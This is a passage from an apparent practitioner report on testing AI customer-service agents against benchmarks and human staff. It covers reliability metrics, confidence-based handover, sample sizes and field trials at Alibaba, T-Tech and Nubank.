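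Of the calls that satisfied the simulated caller, 54.2% had failed. A firm that relied on satisfaction scores would miss all of these failures, which made up roughly 30% of all calls in the test. That is higher than the 22.1% limit in the earlier worked example where an error costs only $20, although some of these failures would do little harm and ordinary calls are easier than the test calls.

Human callers can be misled too. In Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), paid participants tried the same errand with two unidentified AI agents and chose the one they preferred. The favourite, a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, completed 74.6% of the errands, while the most accurate agent, Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0, completed 94.7%. Participants tended to prefer systems that replied quickly and sounded natural, and some calls sounded successful even though the booking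 or order had failed.

### Slow replies and badly handled complaints

EVA-Bench scores accuracy and the caller's experience separately. To pass on accuracy, an AI agent has to leave the right records, keep to the policy and the facts, and read out details such as codes and amounts correctly. To pass on experience, it has to reply at the right moment, keep its answers short enough to follow by ear, and move the call forward. None of the 12 systems passed more than half of its calls on both measures. The most accurate system, a chain built on GPT-5.4, passed 50% on accuracy but under 1% on experience, largely because it replied too slowly.

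GPT-Realtime-1.5, a speech-to-speech model, came closest to balancing accuracy and experience, scoring 47% and 57%. It left the right records on 74% of calls, so the checks on what it said lowered its accuracy score by 27 points. A vendor that counts only correct records could advertise the 74%. These scores are averages over single attempts. Bogavelli and colleagues also report pass^k, the chance of succeeding in all of k attempts at the same task, which is much lower.

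Complaints need a different test because two good outcomes may leave different records. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,500 typed complaints built from public exchanges on X between customers and airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride-hailing and delivery firms. The simulated customer starts with part of the story, reveals more depending on how the AI agent replies, and can leave after losing patience. A grader then scores the AI agent from 1 to 5 on how it treated the customer, how it ran the process, and how fair the remedy was.

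GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best, averaging about 3.4 to 3.7 in each industry. The models scored higher on the remedy than on their manner or process, and they often offered compensation before they understood the complaint. They did much better when they had the whole story from the start, which suggests they ask too few questions. Early offers can waste money. Qwen3-32B offered 40% more compensation than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but scored lower.

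Written guidance on procedure raised GPT-5's score from 3.45 to 3.92 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 3.50 to 3.90. Adding guidance based on cases lowered the scores to 3.58 and 3.64, so a longer brief can be worse than a shorter one. GPT-5 was the main grader and could have favoured its own replies, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro narrowly beat it overall. The researchers also compared GPT-5's grades with those of three other models and with human ratings.

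A customer's acceptance of a resolution is a poor measure of how well the AI agent handled the complaint. Customers accepted GPT-5's resolutions in 95% to 99% of cases, but GPT-5 scored only 3.1 to 3.5 for manner. GPT-4o mini, a small and older model, lost between a third and a half of its customers. A firm that uses a cheap model for complaints could lose many of the customers it most needs to keep.

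### How much the scores depend on the choice of calls

The same model can look nearly ready or hopeless depending on the test. The human callers in the Speech Agent Arena had simple tasks, such as booking a dental check-up or ordering two pizzas and a side for under $45. The Arena score counts only the final booking or order.

| Model | Simple errands, human callers | τ-Voice | VAmoS Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
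| Gemini 3.8 Live | 94.6% | 30.1% | 40.1% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 91.2% | 45.7% | 37.9% |

Meyer and colleagues deliberately chose hard calls. They began with 112 single requests, of which a trial AI agent completed 94, or 84%. They combined the requests into 2,008 longer calls and picked 100 that they predicted would succeed 27% of the time. The 14 AI agents completed 29.1%. Hard calls help distinguish strong systems from weak ones, because easy calls would bunch the scores near the top. But the result doesn't show how often an AI agent would fail on the broadband company's own line, where many customers want only one thing. To measure that, a firm has to draw its test calls at random from its own recordings, with each kind of call in the same proportion.

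Some tasks are also faulty. If the official answer to a task is wrong, a perfect AI agent fails it, and one that makes the same mistake as the task's author passes. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the 50 airline tasks from the original τ-bench. Sierra released a new version with corrected tasks in March 2026, so scores from before and after may not be comparable. Meyer and colleagues say they cannot prove that the three tasks every AI agent failed in VAmoS Energy are solvable. A firm writing its own test should have somebody who knows the rules work through each task first. Bogavelli and colleagues used human reviewers and ran strong text models on the scenarios to find mistakes.

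### Simulated callers who stray and systems without tuning

The simulated customer is also a language model, and it doesn't always follow its instructions. It may skip a request, offer a figure it should have asked for, or hang up while waiting for the agent. Meyer and colleagues removed 305 of their 4,200 calls for this reason. In 85 of those, the agent was Vapi, whose filler phrases during a pause prompted the simulated caller to hang up. In EVA-Bench, 12.0% of the calls in a sample needed a rerun, nearly always because the caller had strayed from its goal. Artificial Analysis also reruns calls in which the caller contradicts its instructions.

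The original τ-Voice study had no such automatic check. The simulated caller caused 21% of the failures in one group of reviewed calls and 10% in another, so the study's scores are probably a little low. The simulated caller's errors can also make a call easier, which is why Meyer and colleagues removed passes as well as failures. Removing these calls raised the overall completion rate only from 27.2% to 29.1%.

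The systems in the two VAmoS tests are also not the best their makers could offer, because Veris AI built one configuration for each vendor and gave every system the same instructions. In VAmoS Energy, the six systems that ran on the small model GPT-4.1 mini scored from 17.3% to 36.4%, so the software around a model matters a great deal. A stronger model would probably raise all six scores, and a vendor that spends a month on one client's calls should beat them. Before buying, a firm should ask the vendor to prove it on test calls the vendor has not seen, since tuning an AI agent on the test calls can raise its score without making it any better for customers.

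### When the grader is also an AI

A language model that grades calls can also make mistakes, and the evidence on how often it does is conflicting. In EVA-Bench, AI graders agreed with language specialists about as well as the specialists agreed with each other. Kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.78 to 0.85 between the AI graders and the specialists, and 0.74 to 0.83 among the specialists.

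The results were much worse at Sprinklr, which sells customer-service software. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) had people and two language models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, score 242 conversations about shop orders and phone faults. The AI graders gave much higher scores for whether the AI agent still reached the customer's goal after mishearing something. On the phone-fault calls, the human scores were only 12% to 27% as high. People also recorded far more safety events. On the phone-fault calls, their scores on the two safety measures were three to six times the AI graders' scores. People and the AI graders agreed closely on simpler matters, such as whether the AI agent wasted the customer's time with extra turns.

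Human scorers disagree about the difficult measures too. In one set of shop calls, one scorer's average for reaching the goal after mishearing was 0.65, while the other two averaged 0.20 and 0.26. So people and AI graders differ partly because the question leaves too much to judgement.

AI graders do better with narrow questions that have definite answers. Meyer and colleagues told their AI grader which facts to look for, such as an amount, and where in the call each should appear. Across 744 such checks, the grader agreed with a conventional program on 99.1%. Its verdict on the whole call matched the program's on 85 of 88 calls with these checks, but on only 76 when it worked from general descriptions instead. When the grader and the program disagreed, each was right about half the time, so the program also makes mistakes.

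The remaining errors can raise or lower a score. Meyer and colleagues checked 116 verdicts they suspected were wrong and found that the grader had wrongly failed 43 calls and wrongly passed one. Sprinklr's graders, by contrast, were too lenient. People should therefore recheck a random sample of both passes and failures. Sprinklr's scorers needed 24 to 36 minutes per conversation, and at that speed one person would need 40 to 60 hours to check 100 calls.

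### Putting staff through the same test

None of these tests includes a score for human staff on the same tasks, so a firm cannot tell from them whether its own staff would score above 44.7% on VAmoS Energy. Staff would surely cope better with a television, but some would forget the third request on a long call. They might also trust the misleading zero in the three tasks that every AI agent failed.

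A firm can fill this gap cheaply by connecting the simulated customers to its ordinary phone line and having a cross-section of staff take the same calls, with the same database and grader. If staff complete 85 of 100 calls, their true rate is probably within about seven points of 85%. Staff should know that the calls are part of a test. Because they may then try harder than usual, the firm should compare their scores with its baseline from recorded calls. If staff complete 50% of the calls and the AI agent completes 45%, the problem is mostly in the rules or the tools, and fixing those would help both.

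## Testing whether the AI succeeds every time and knows when to hand over

An AI agent that completes 80 of 100 test calls may fail on the same 20 every time the test is run, or on a different 20 each time. Running the test once doesn't show which. If the agent always fails on the same kinds of call, the firm can give those to staff. If it fails at random, the firm has to rely on it to recognise when a call is going wrong and hand over.

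### Two AI agents with the same average

Suppose the broadband company gets five equally common kinds of billing call and is comparing two AI agents, Steady and Erratic. Steady always gets four kinds right and always gets the fifth wrong, perhaps refunds for customers on a payment plan. Erratic gets each kind right four times in five. Both are right on 80% of calls.

Steady and Erratic differ in pass^k, the chance of succeeding at the same task in all of k attempts. If an AI agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and the attempts are independent, it succeeds k times in a row with probability p^k. Pass^k is the average of p^k over all the tasks. For Steady, p is 1 on four tasks and 0 on the fifth, so pass^k is 80% however large k is. For Erratic, pass^k is 0.8^k.

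| Attempts at each task (k) | Steady's pass^k | Erratic's pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 64% |
| 3 | 80% | 51% |
| 5 | 80% | 33% |
| 8 | 80% | 17% |

A vendor might instead quote pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Erratic's pass@5 is 99.97%, but a customer on the phone usually gets one attempt.

The company can deploy Steady on four kinds of call and send the fifth to staff, as long as it can recognise the fifth kind early, for example from the payment plan on the account. Steady then makes no errors on the calls it keeps. Erratic would get 20% of its calls wrong whichever kinds it kept. In the earlier example, that is just under the 22.1% limit for errors that cost $20, but far above the 5.7% limit for errors that cost $500. So the company could use Erratic for questions where a mistake costs little, such as whether a router has been posted, but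 not for refunds or cancellations. Erratic would also do for jobs where software can check the result and try again, because at least one of two attempts succeeds 96% of the time, but a second attempt doesn't help once the AI agent has told a caller the wrong deadline.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues say in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that an AI agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. By the cost formula, this is right if each error costs $500 and too strict if each costs $20.

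Steady's weakness is that it repeats its errors, which the cost formula leaves out. If Steady is wrong about payment plans and the test doesn't cover them, every customer with a plan gets the same wrong answer, even on a second call.

The company has to repeat its test calls to tell the two apart. Suppose it runs 100 different calls once each and approves the 80 or so that pass. Steady will keep getting those right, but Erratic will keep failing about one in five of them. Even if the company runs each of the 100 calls five times, Erratic will pass all five runs on about 33 of them by luck. The company should therefore run the approved calls again before it relies on the approvals.

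### Princeton's results on 26 airline tasks

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. One of their two tests was the corrected set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They divide reliability into four parts:

- **Consistency** is whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, take similar steps and use similar amounts of computing.
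- **Robustness** is how much accuracy remains when tools fail, data formats change or customers word their requests differently.
- **Predictability** is whether the AI agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety** is how often the AI agent breaks a rule, and how much harm that could do.

For a single task, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half succeed. Steady scores 1.00 and Erratic 0.36. An AI that fails every time also scores 1, so the score means little without the accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, is an example.

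| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Share of accuracy kept when requests were reworded | Runs with no rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.79 | 84% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 92% | 97% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 100% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.66 | 79% | 88% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 100% | 36% |

The Gemini rows come from Princeton's *Provider* listing for Google, and the other two come from its entries for GPT-5.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. The top three are too close to rank because only two runs separate 82.1% from 79.5%.

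These figures fit three runs of each task, not the five that the paper describes. GPT-5.5's 79.5% is 62 of 78 runs, and no whole number of passes out of 130 runs gives that percentage. With three runs, accuracy and outcome consistency together determine how many tasks a model passed every time. Each of the top three models passed all three runs on 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks, or about 70%. Over three runs, Steady would pass 80% of tasks every time and Erratic 51%, so these models are closer to Steady. At least some of their failures are on tasks that they fail every time, and a firm could find those tasks and route them to staff.

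In March 2026, the best entry in Princeton's *Benchmark* listing had 83.1% accuracy and a consistency of 0.82. The 0.82 is an average that includes the steps taken and the computing used, and outcome consistency alone was 0.77. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the formula also wrongly gave a zero to any task with mixed results. The 0.77 therefore meant that 20 of the 26 tasks ended the same way on every run, and it can't be compared with the newer scores.

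Some variation in results remains even when a firm tries to remove it. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in every model that allows this, and repeated runs of the same task still ended differently. They suggest causes such as rounding and server load.

Rewording customers' requests reduced accuracy more than faulty tools did. When the researchers rewrote the requests with typos, abbreviations and half-sentences, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 84% of its accuracy, which would take it from 82% to about 69%, while GPT-5.5 lost nothing. When they injected faults such as timeouts into a fifth of the requests to tools, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash lost no accuracy. A firm should therefore test each task in several wordings, preferably taken from its own recordings.

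On safety, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 5 of its 78 runs, as judged by GPT-4o, an older model. Across the models, the most common breach was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare but severe failures. That choice suits a billing line, where one breach can cost more than many slow or clumsy calls.

Rabanser and colleagues also found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over the two years, and that small models were often as consistent as large ones. They accept that a model that is always right would also be reliable, but none of the models they tested came close to that. Newer models now on sale may do better.

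### Choosing when to hand over

To hand over the right calls, an AI agent needs a confidence signal, which is a number that tends to be lower for calls the agent will get wrong. The firm sets a cut-off, and the agent hands over every call that scores below it. A higher cut-off sends more calls to staff and leaves fewer unnoticed errors.

Suppose the broadband company lets its AI agent finish 1,000 test calls, records its confidence on each, and finds 143 unnoticed errors. As before, an AI attempt costs $0.50, a staff call costs $5, a handover adds $2, and the staff error rate is 5%.

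| Cut-off | Calls handed over | Unnoticed errors on kept calls | Error rate on kept calls | Average cost, $20 errors | Average cost, $500 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 143 | 14.3% | $3.36 | $72.00 |
| 70% | 150 | 68 | 8.0% | $3.06 | $39.30 |
| 85% | 350 | 28 | 4.3% | $3.86 | $25.70 |
| 95% | 600 | 8 | 2.0% | $5.46 | $23.70 |
| Staff take every call | – | – | – | $6.00 | $30.00 |

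The best cut-off is 70% when errors cost $20 and 95% when they cost $500. Raising the cut-off from 70% to 85% hands over 200 more calls and removes 40 errors, or five handovers for each error avoided. Those five handovers cost $40 and save $20 when an error costs $20, but cost $160 and save $500 when an error costs $500.

The benefit depends entirely on how well the signal picks out the calls the AI would get wrong. If the company handed over 60% of calls at random, the error rate on the rest would stay at 14.3%, and with $500 errors the average call would cost $48.30, far more than a call handled by staff.

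Some handovers shouldn't depend on how confident the AI agent is. A refund above its $100 limit goes to staff, and so does a customer who asks for a person.

### How well AI agents judge their own work

A confidence signal can be good in two ways. It is calibrated if, for example, the AI agent gets about 80% of calls right when it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates if calls that go right get higher scores than calls that go wrong. Discrimination is usually measured as the chance that a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

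An AI agent can be calibrated and still give a firm no help in deciding which calls to hand over. Erratic would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 80% confidence on every call, but no cut-off could separate its good calls from its bad ones. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. If calls with a reported confidence of 90% are right 75% of the time, the firm can raise the cut-off. Rabanser and colleagues likewise point out that ranking the calls allows a firm to automate some and review the rest.

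They asked each model, after it had finished a task, to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

| Model | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.33 | 0.41 |

A calibration of 0.89 means that GPT-5.5's stated confidence differed from its actual success rate by 11 percentage points on average. The two newest Gemini models' confidence ratings were fairly well calibrated but barely separated successes from failures. The made-up signal in the cut-off example has a discrimination of about 0.83, higher than any of these models, so a firm that relied on a model's own rating should expect less benefit than the table shows. The discrimination scores are rough because they come from only 26 tasks with few failures.

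Faulty test tasks distort these scores too. Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration was only 0.56 on all 50 original airline tasks, 24 of which have known faults. When the answer key is wrong, a model that is confident and right gets marked wrong and looks overconfident. A firm should fix the faults in its test before it judges its AI agent's confidence.

Asking for a rating only at the end is too late to stop a wrong refund. A firm could ask for one just before the AI agent changes a record, and use the rating at the end to pick calls for staff to check. It could have a second model judge the call, though Rabanser and colleagues point out that this adds delay and cost. They also mention training a separate program to predict failures from marked examples. They consider this impractical for most users, but a firm that has already scored thousands of its own calls has the examples. The program could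 use evidence from the call itself, such as the caller having to repeat her account number three times.

A simpler test is to give the AI agent some cases that only staff should handle and count how many it hands over. Adelante, a company that ranks models for customer support, does this with 162 typed cases at a simulated travel-goods shop. Its *gemini-3.5-flash for customer support agents* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash handed over 96% of the cases that needed a person and 12% of those it could have solved. Gemini 3 Flash, an older and cheaper model, handed over 88% and 10%, according to Adelante's *gemini-3-flash for customer support agents*.

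If 100 of every 1,000 contacts need a person, Gemini 3.5 Flash would miss 4 of them instead of 12, but would hand over 18 more solvable contacts. At $7 each, those handovers would cost $126 and avoid 8 missed cases, so Gemini 3.5 Flash is the better choice if a missed case costs more than about $16. The gap between the models is based on few cases, though, and could be partly chance.

### How many test calls it takes

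A firm may want to claim that its AI agent makes harmful errors on fewer than 1% of calls. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 calls would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 error-free calls are enough to claim a rate under 1% with 95% confidence. This matches the earlier rule of thumb for daily checks, 3 divided by the rate, which gives 3,000 error-free calls for a rate under 0.1%. If errors do turn up, the firm needs more calls to support the same claim.

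| Harmful errors found | Calls needed to support "under 1%" | Calls needed to support "under 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |

The firm has to set the number of test calls before it starts. If the AI makes one error in 300 calls, and then passes the same 300 after the firm corrects its instructions, the firm has shown only that it fixed that error.

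The test calls also have to be different from each other. Suppose the firm gets 300 clean runs by repeating 60 calls five times each. If its AI agent is like Steady, the repeats add no information about other kinds of call, and the result supports only an error rate under 5%, because 3/60 is 5%. The repeats measure consistency, but the firm would have to test more different calls to show that the error rate on the live line is lower.

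Comparing the AI agent with staff takes far more calls, because both error rates are uncertain. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 95% confidence level, each side needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

calls, where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. If staff err on 5% of calls, the numbers are as follows.

| AI agent's true error rate | Calls needed on each side |
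|---|---|
| 10% | about 430 |
| 8% | about 1,060 |
| 7% | about 2,210 |
| 6% | a little over 8,100 |

At half an hour per call, one person would need about two years to score 8,100 calls by hand, and a firm would have to score that many for staff and again for the AI agent. It can reduce the number by giving staff and the AI agent the same simulated calls, because calls that both get right or both get wrong cancel out of the comparison. If both fail on the same 3% of calls, telling a 5% failure rate from a 6% one takes about 3,900 calls each instead of 8,100.

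Many firms don't need to distinguish a 5% error rate from a 6% one. If an error costs $20, an AI agent that errs on 10% of calls is still well within the limit, and a few hundred calls can show that. If an error costs $500, the limit is 5.7%, so a one-point difference can decide whether the AI agent saves money. Very rare disasters can't practically be tested for, because supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 calls without one. This is another reason to let only staff take the most dangerous actions.

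### Reporting one number that means something

Baali and Raj propose the Inquesto Score as a standard way to report the result. It is the percentage of calls in a fixed set that reach the caller's goal without a serious failure. They sort failures into five levels of severity, and a call fails if it contains a failure at level 3 or above.

| Severity | Example | Fails the call? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, cosmetic | Replies average more than 60 words | No |
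| 2, degraded experience | The AI agent starts talking before the caller has finished | No |
| 3, functional failure | A reply comes more than three seconds late | Yes |
| 4, material risk | The AI agent promises a refund and never issues it | Yes |
| 5, critical failure | An impostor gets account details | Yes |

The score comes with the test version, the number of calls and a margin of error, as in "Inquesto v0.1 = 44.8% (95% CI 39.3–50.4; n = 306)". This shows that the AI agent failed more than half the calls, which would be harder to see in an average of accuracy, speed and politeness. Separate scores cover noisy lines, identity checks and the group of speakers for whom the AI agent does worst. In one of the 13 set-ups that Baali and Raj tested, that group's pass rate was 15 percentage points below the reference voice's.

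The score depends on the whole system that answers the phone, not just the language model. The same Llama model scored 36 when the researchers ran it on their own computers and 20 when they used it through an outside service, where it replied more slowly and skipped identity checks more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 26 on the phone but would have scored 66 on a written transcript, mostly because its replies on the phone were slow.

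The score depends on which failures count as serious. Counting level 2 failures as well would lower the scores by 13 points on average, and counting only levels 4 and 5 would raise them by about 25. The ranking can also change. Claude Haiku 4.5 came sixth of the 13 set-ups but would come first if only levels 4 and 5 counted, because a slow reply is a level 3 failure. A firm should therefore decide how much slow replies matter before using the score to choose an AI agent. The score also depends partly on the AI grader. A second grader agreed with the first on 82% of decisions about whether the caller had reached the goal, but on only 68% of decisions about whether the AI agent had ignored a correction.

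The proposal has two gaps. The 306 calls are versions of 30 scenarios with different voices and line noise, so the margin of error is probably too narrow for calls of a new kind. The score also doesn't measure consistency, because the test doesn't repeat identical calls. A firm can fill both gaps by drawing many different calls from its own recordings and measuring pass^k on a sample of them.

The broadband company's report might then read: "In test version 3 for billing calls, the AI agent kept 600 different calls. It handled 91.0% fully correctly (95% interval 88.4% to 93.0%) and made harmful errors on 1.0% (0.5% to 2.2%). Its pass^5 on 100 of the calls was 84%." The whole interval for harmful errors is below the 5.7% limit that applies when an AI error costs $500. If an error costs $1,500, the limit is 1.9%, which falls inside the interval, so the company would need to test more calls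 to be sure the rate is below the limit.

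## Comparing AI with human staff on live support contacts

The broadband company's test report covers only simulated calls. Real customers lose patience, ask for a person and ring back when a refund doesn't arrive, so the company also has to compare its AI agent with its staff on live contacts. It should assign each contact at random to the AI agent or a member of staff, because otherwise the AI agent tends to get the easy ones. Few firms have published randomized trials of this kind for support work, and most of those trials cover typed chats, not phone calls.

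### Alibaba's AI agent with staff behind it

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reported in May 2026 on a large trial on Taobao, Alibaba's main online shopping site. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly gave 302 of 647 customer service workers an AI agent to supervise, while the other 345 worked as before. The AI agent took only standard problems that Alibaba had classed as suitable, which made up 5.8% of the 680,676 chats in the study. A worker watched each of these chats while also handling other customers, and could take over at any time. Monitoring software flagged chats that seemed to be going wrong and passed them to the same worker.

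The AI agent ran from 15 to 31 August. Staff had handled every chat in the two weeks before, so the researchers could measure how much each group changed. They recorded each chat's length, the customer's rating out of five, and whether the customer came back about the same problem within seven days.

| Effect of the AI agent | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats suitable for AI | 15% shorter | +2.3 points (not significant) | −0.41 |
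| Other chats | 2% shorter | +0.2 points (not significant) | +0.09 |
| All chats | 3% shorter | +0.3 points (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) |

The paper gives durations on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts them to ordinary percentages.

Customers came back after 43% of all the chats in the study, so Taobao's staff often left problems open too. On the suitable chats, the 2.3-point rise in repeat contacts could be due to chance, but that doesn't prove the AI agent did as well as staff, because the 95% range runs from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 5.2. The rise was statistically significant when the researchers analysed the data by the hour instead of by the day. Before a trial, a firm should decide how large a shortfall against staff it would accept, which statisticians call the non-inferiority margin, and then check afterwards that the whole 95% range falls within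 it. With a margin of three points, Alibaba's AI agent would not have passed.

Staff who had the AI agent got slightly better ratings on the chats they still handled themselves. They switched away from those chats less often, presumably because the AI agent had taken some of their other work. A firm that measured only the contacts the AI agent handled would miss this benefit.

### Why late handovers fail

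The AI agent took 11,069 chats during the trial. The researchers sorted them by how they ended and matched each one with a similar chat handled by a human agent.

| How the chat went | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI agent finished it alone | 35.0% | 48% shorter | −0.6 points (not significant) | −0.86 |
| Software passed it on because the problem was too hard | 44.1% | 21% longer | +0.4 points (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
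| Software passed it on because the customer was frustrated | 8.6% | 50% longer | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Staff stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | 10% longer | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

Staff took over early in the chat when the AI agent met a problem beyond its abilities. These chats took longer, but the customers ended up no worse off. When signs of customer frustration triggered the handover, it came late in the chat. Those customers came back more often and gave much lower ratings, even though a person had finished the job.

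Staff seem to have tried less hard with frustrated customers. After taking over from the AI agent, they sent these customers an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 when the problem was too hard for the AI. They also replied more slowly, asked fewer questions and offered fewer solutions, but were just as sympathetic. The researchers think staff believed they could no longer satisfy these customers. Pay may have mattered too, because Alibaba's quality bonus apparently didn't apply to chats it had classed as suitable for AI. But the same pay rules covered the hard problems, where staff made more effort, so pay can't be the whole explanation.

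These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main results because the chats that went wrong weren't a random sample. Some of the frustrated customers would have been angry with anybody, so the figures probably overstate the harm of a late handover. The chats that the AI agent finished alone were also the ones that went smoothly, so their results make it look better than it is.

Even so, a firm can act on the finding cheaply by having its AI agent hand over a call as soon as the caller has made the same request twice, without waiting for her to get angry. The firm should also set a higher handover cost in the cost formula for calls where the customer is already frustrated. The formula assumes that staff make errors at their usual rate on handed-over calls, which seems to be wrong for those customers.

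The AI agent finished about a third of the chats that Alibaba had chosen for it without human help, or roughly 2% of all chats. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, concludes in *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* (Tuck School of Business) that "we are far from being able to automate customer service completely". That is a fair reading of this trial, but an AI agent from 2024 is poor evidence of what a firm can buy in December 2026.

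### Trials of newer AI agents

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that showed much higher automation on a narrower job. The company T-Tech built an AI agent to answer questions about its referral programme, which pays bonuses for bringing in friends. For eight days, customers were randomly assigned to either the AI agent or the company's older scripted bot. Each handled about 17,500 conversations.

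| Result | Older bot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without staff | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customers who came back within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Reviewed conversations with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |

The AI agent also cut the time staff spent per customer by 30%. Expert reviewers found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 reviewed samples of its work, below the company's limit of 5%. Stoianov and colleagues count closed conversations, whether or not the problem was solved. If repeat contacts were spread evenly over all conversations, the AI agent closed about 57% of conversations without the customer returning, and the older bot about 42%.

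This is strong evidence that a modern AI agent beats a scripted bot, but the trial had no group of customers who went straight to staff. The AI agent could only read records, so the trial doesn't show how well it would issue refunds. About a quarter of the facts in past staff replies weren't fully supported by the documents and records available to the AI agent, often because it couldn't see the customer's complete record. An AI agent trained simply to imitate those replies would learn to state things it couldn't check.

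T-Tech also found that offline tests can mislead. One version of its AI agent learned to follow the company's model answers more closely, and it won 74% of the decided offline comparisons with the version that the company eventually chose. With live customers, it closed 78.6% of conversations without staff, while the chosen version closed 84.4%. In contrast, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports that offline scores strongly predicted live results at Nubank, a financial company. A firm can't know whether its own offline tests predict live results until it has run both kinds of test.

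Nubank also compared its AI agents with expert staff, using a transactional net promoter score, which comes from asking customers straight after a contact how likely they are to recommend the firm. The AI agents scored within about 1 to 10 points of the experts in four of the five areas of support, from card delivery to credit limits, but the gap was larger in debt management. Nubank's randomised tests compared versions of its AI agents with each other, not with the experts, whose scores came from different customers, apparently including those the AI agents had handed over. Gupta and colleagues point out that a firm can raise satisfaction by passing hard cases and frustrated customers straight to staff. The close scores are therefore encouraging, but they don't show that the AI agents would do as well as the experts with the same customers.

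In *When AI Decides*, Wu, Fang and colleagues studied an AI system that makes refund decisions, in an experiment with nearly one million customers of a large online shopping platform. Some customers could accept a partial refund from the AI and keep the goods, while the others had to send the goods back for a full refund. The platform paid out more in refunds but spent less on processing them, and the customers with the AI option bought more afterwards, so profit rose. Some customers also seemed to start gaming the system. The experiment changed the refund policy and the decision-maker together, so it can't show whether the AI judged claims better than staff would have.

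Evidence from phone lines is more limited. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) reports that an AI agent came to manage more than half of the appointments that patients booked by phone at WellSpan's primary care clinics in the US, and that fewer than 3% of patients refused to talk to it. These figures come from the vendor's side, and the rollout was not randomised. They show that patients will use the system, but not how many got the right appointment.

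The most direct comparison is still to come. *Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments*, a trial registered in July 2026, has students bring assigned problems to either a member of staff or an AI agent without being told which. Withholding that information would show how much of any difference in ratings comes from customers' dislike of machines, though students working from scenario cards may be more patient than customers who have been billed incorrectly.

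### Why helping staff is different from replacing them

Studies of AI that assists staff are often more favourable, and firms sometimes cite them as evidence for replacement. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Taobao of an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and drafted a solution, which staff could send, edit or ignore. Alibaba randomly chose which staff had access. Staff who used it finished chats faster and got better ratings, but customers came back about the same problem within three days as often as before.

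The assistant raised ratings, while the AI agent that talked to customers lowered them. The two trials differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that staff filtered out the assistant's bad suggestions. Staff also did most of the work after the diagnosis, including carrying out the solution and confirming it with the customer. The assistant's trial therefore measured how well people work with it and doesn't show how well it would do alone.

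The assistant mainly helped weaker performers, which also complicates the case for replacement. The top fifth of staff got lower ratings with it, and more of their customers came back. Ni and colleagues suggest that it disrupted the best workers' routines, since they spent longer away from each chat and took longer to reply. They also discuss an earlier study of technical support for business software, in which an assistant helped staff solve more problems per hour, again with most of the gains among the less skilled. Both studies suggest that an assistant can bring weak staff closer to the average, but an AI agent that works alone also has to match the people who are already good.

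AI assistance for staff can also fail when people are most needed to back up an AI agent. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a year-long experiment with 138 staff and more than 250,000 chats. According to the Alibaba researchers' summary, AI suggestions sped up replies and improved some customers' mood, but worked badly when staff had to recover from an earlier failure.

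### AI voices in job interviews

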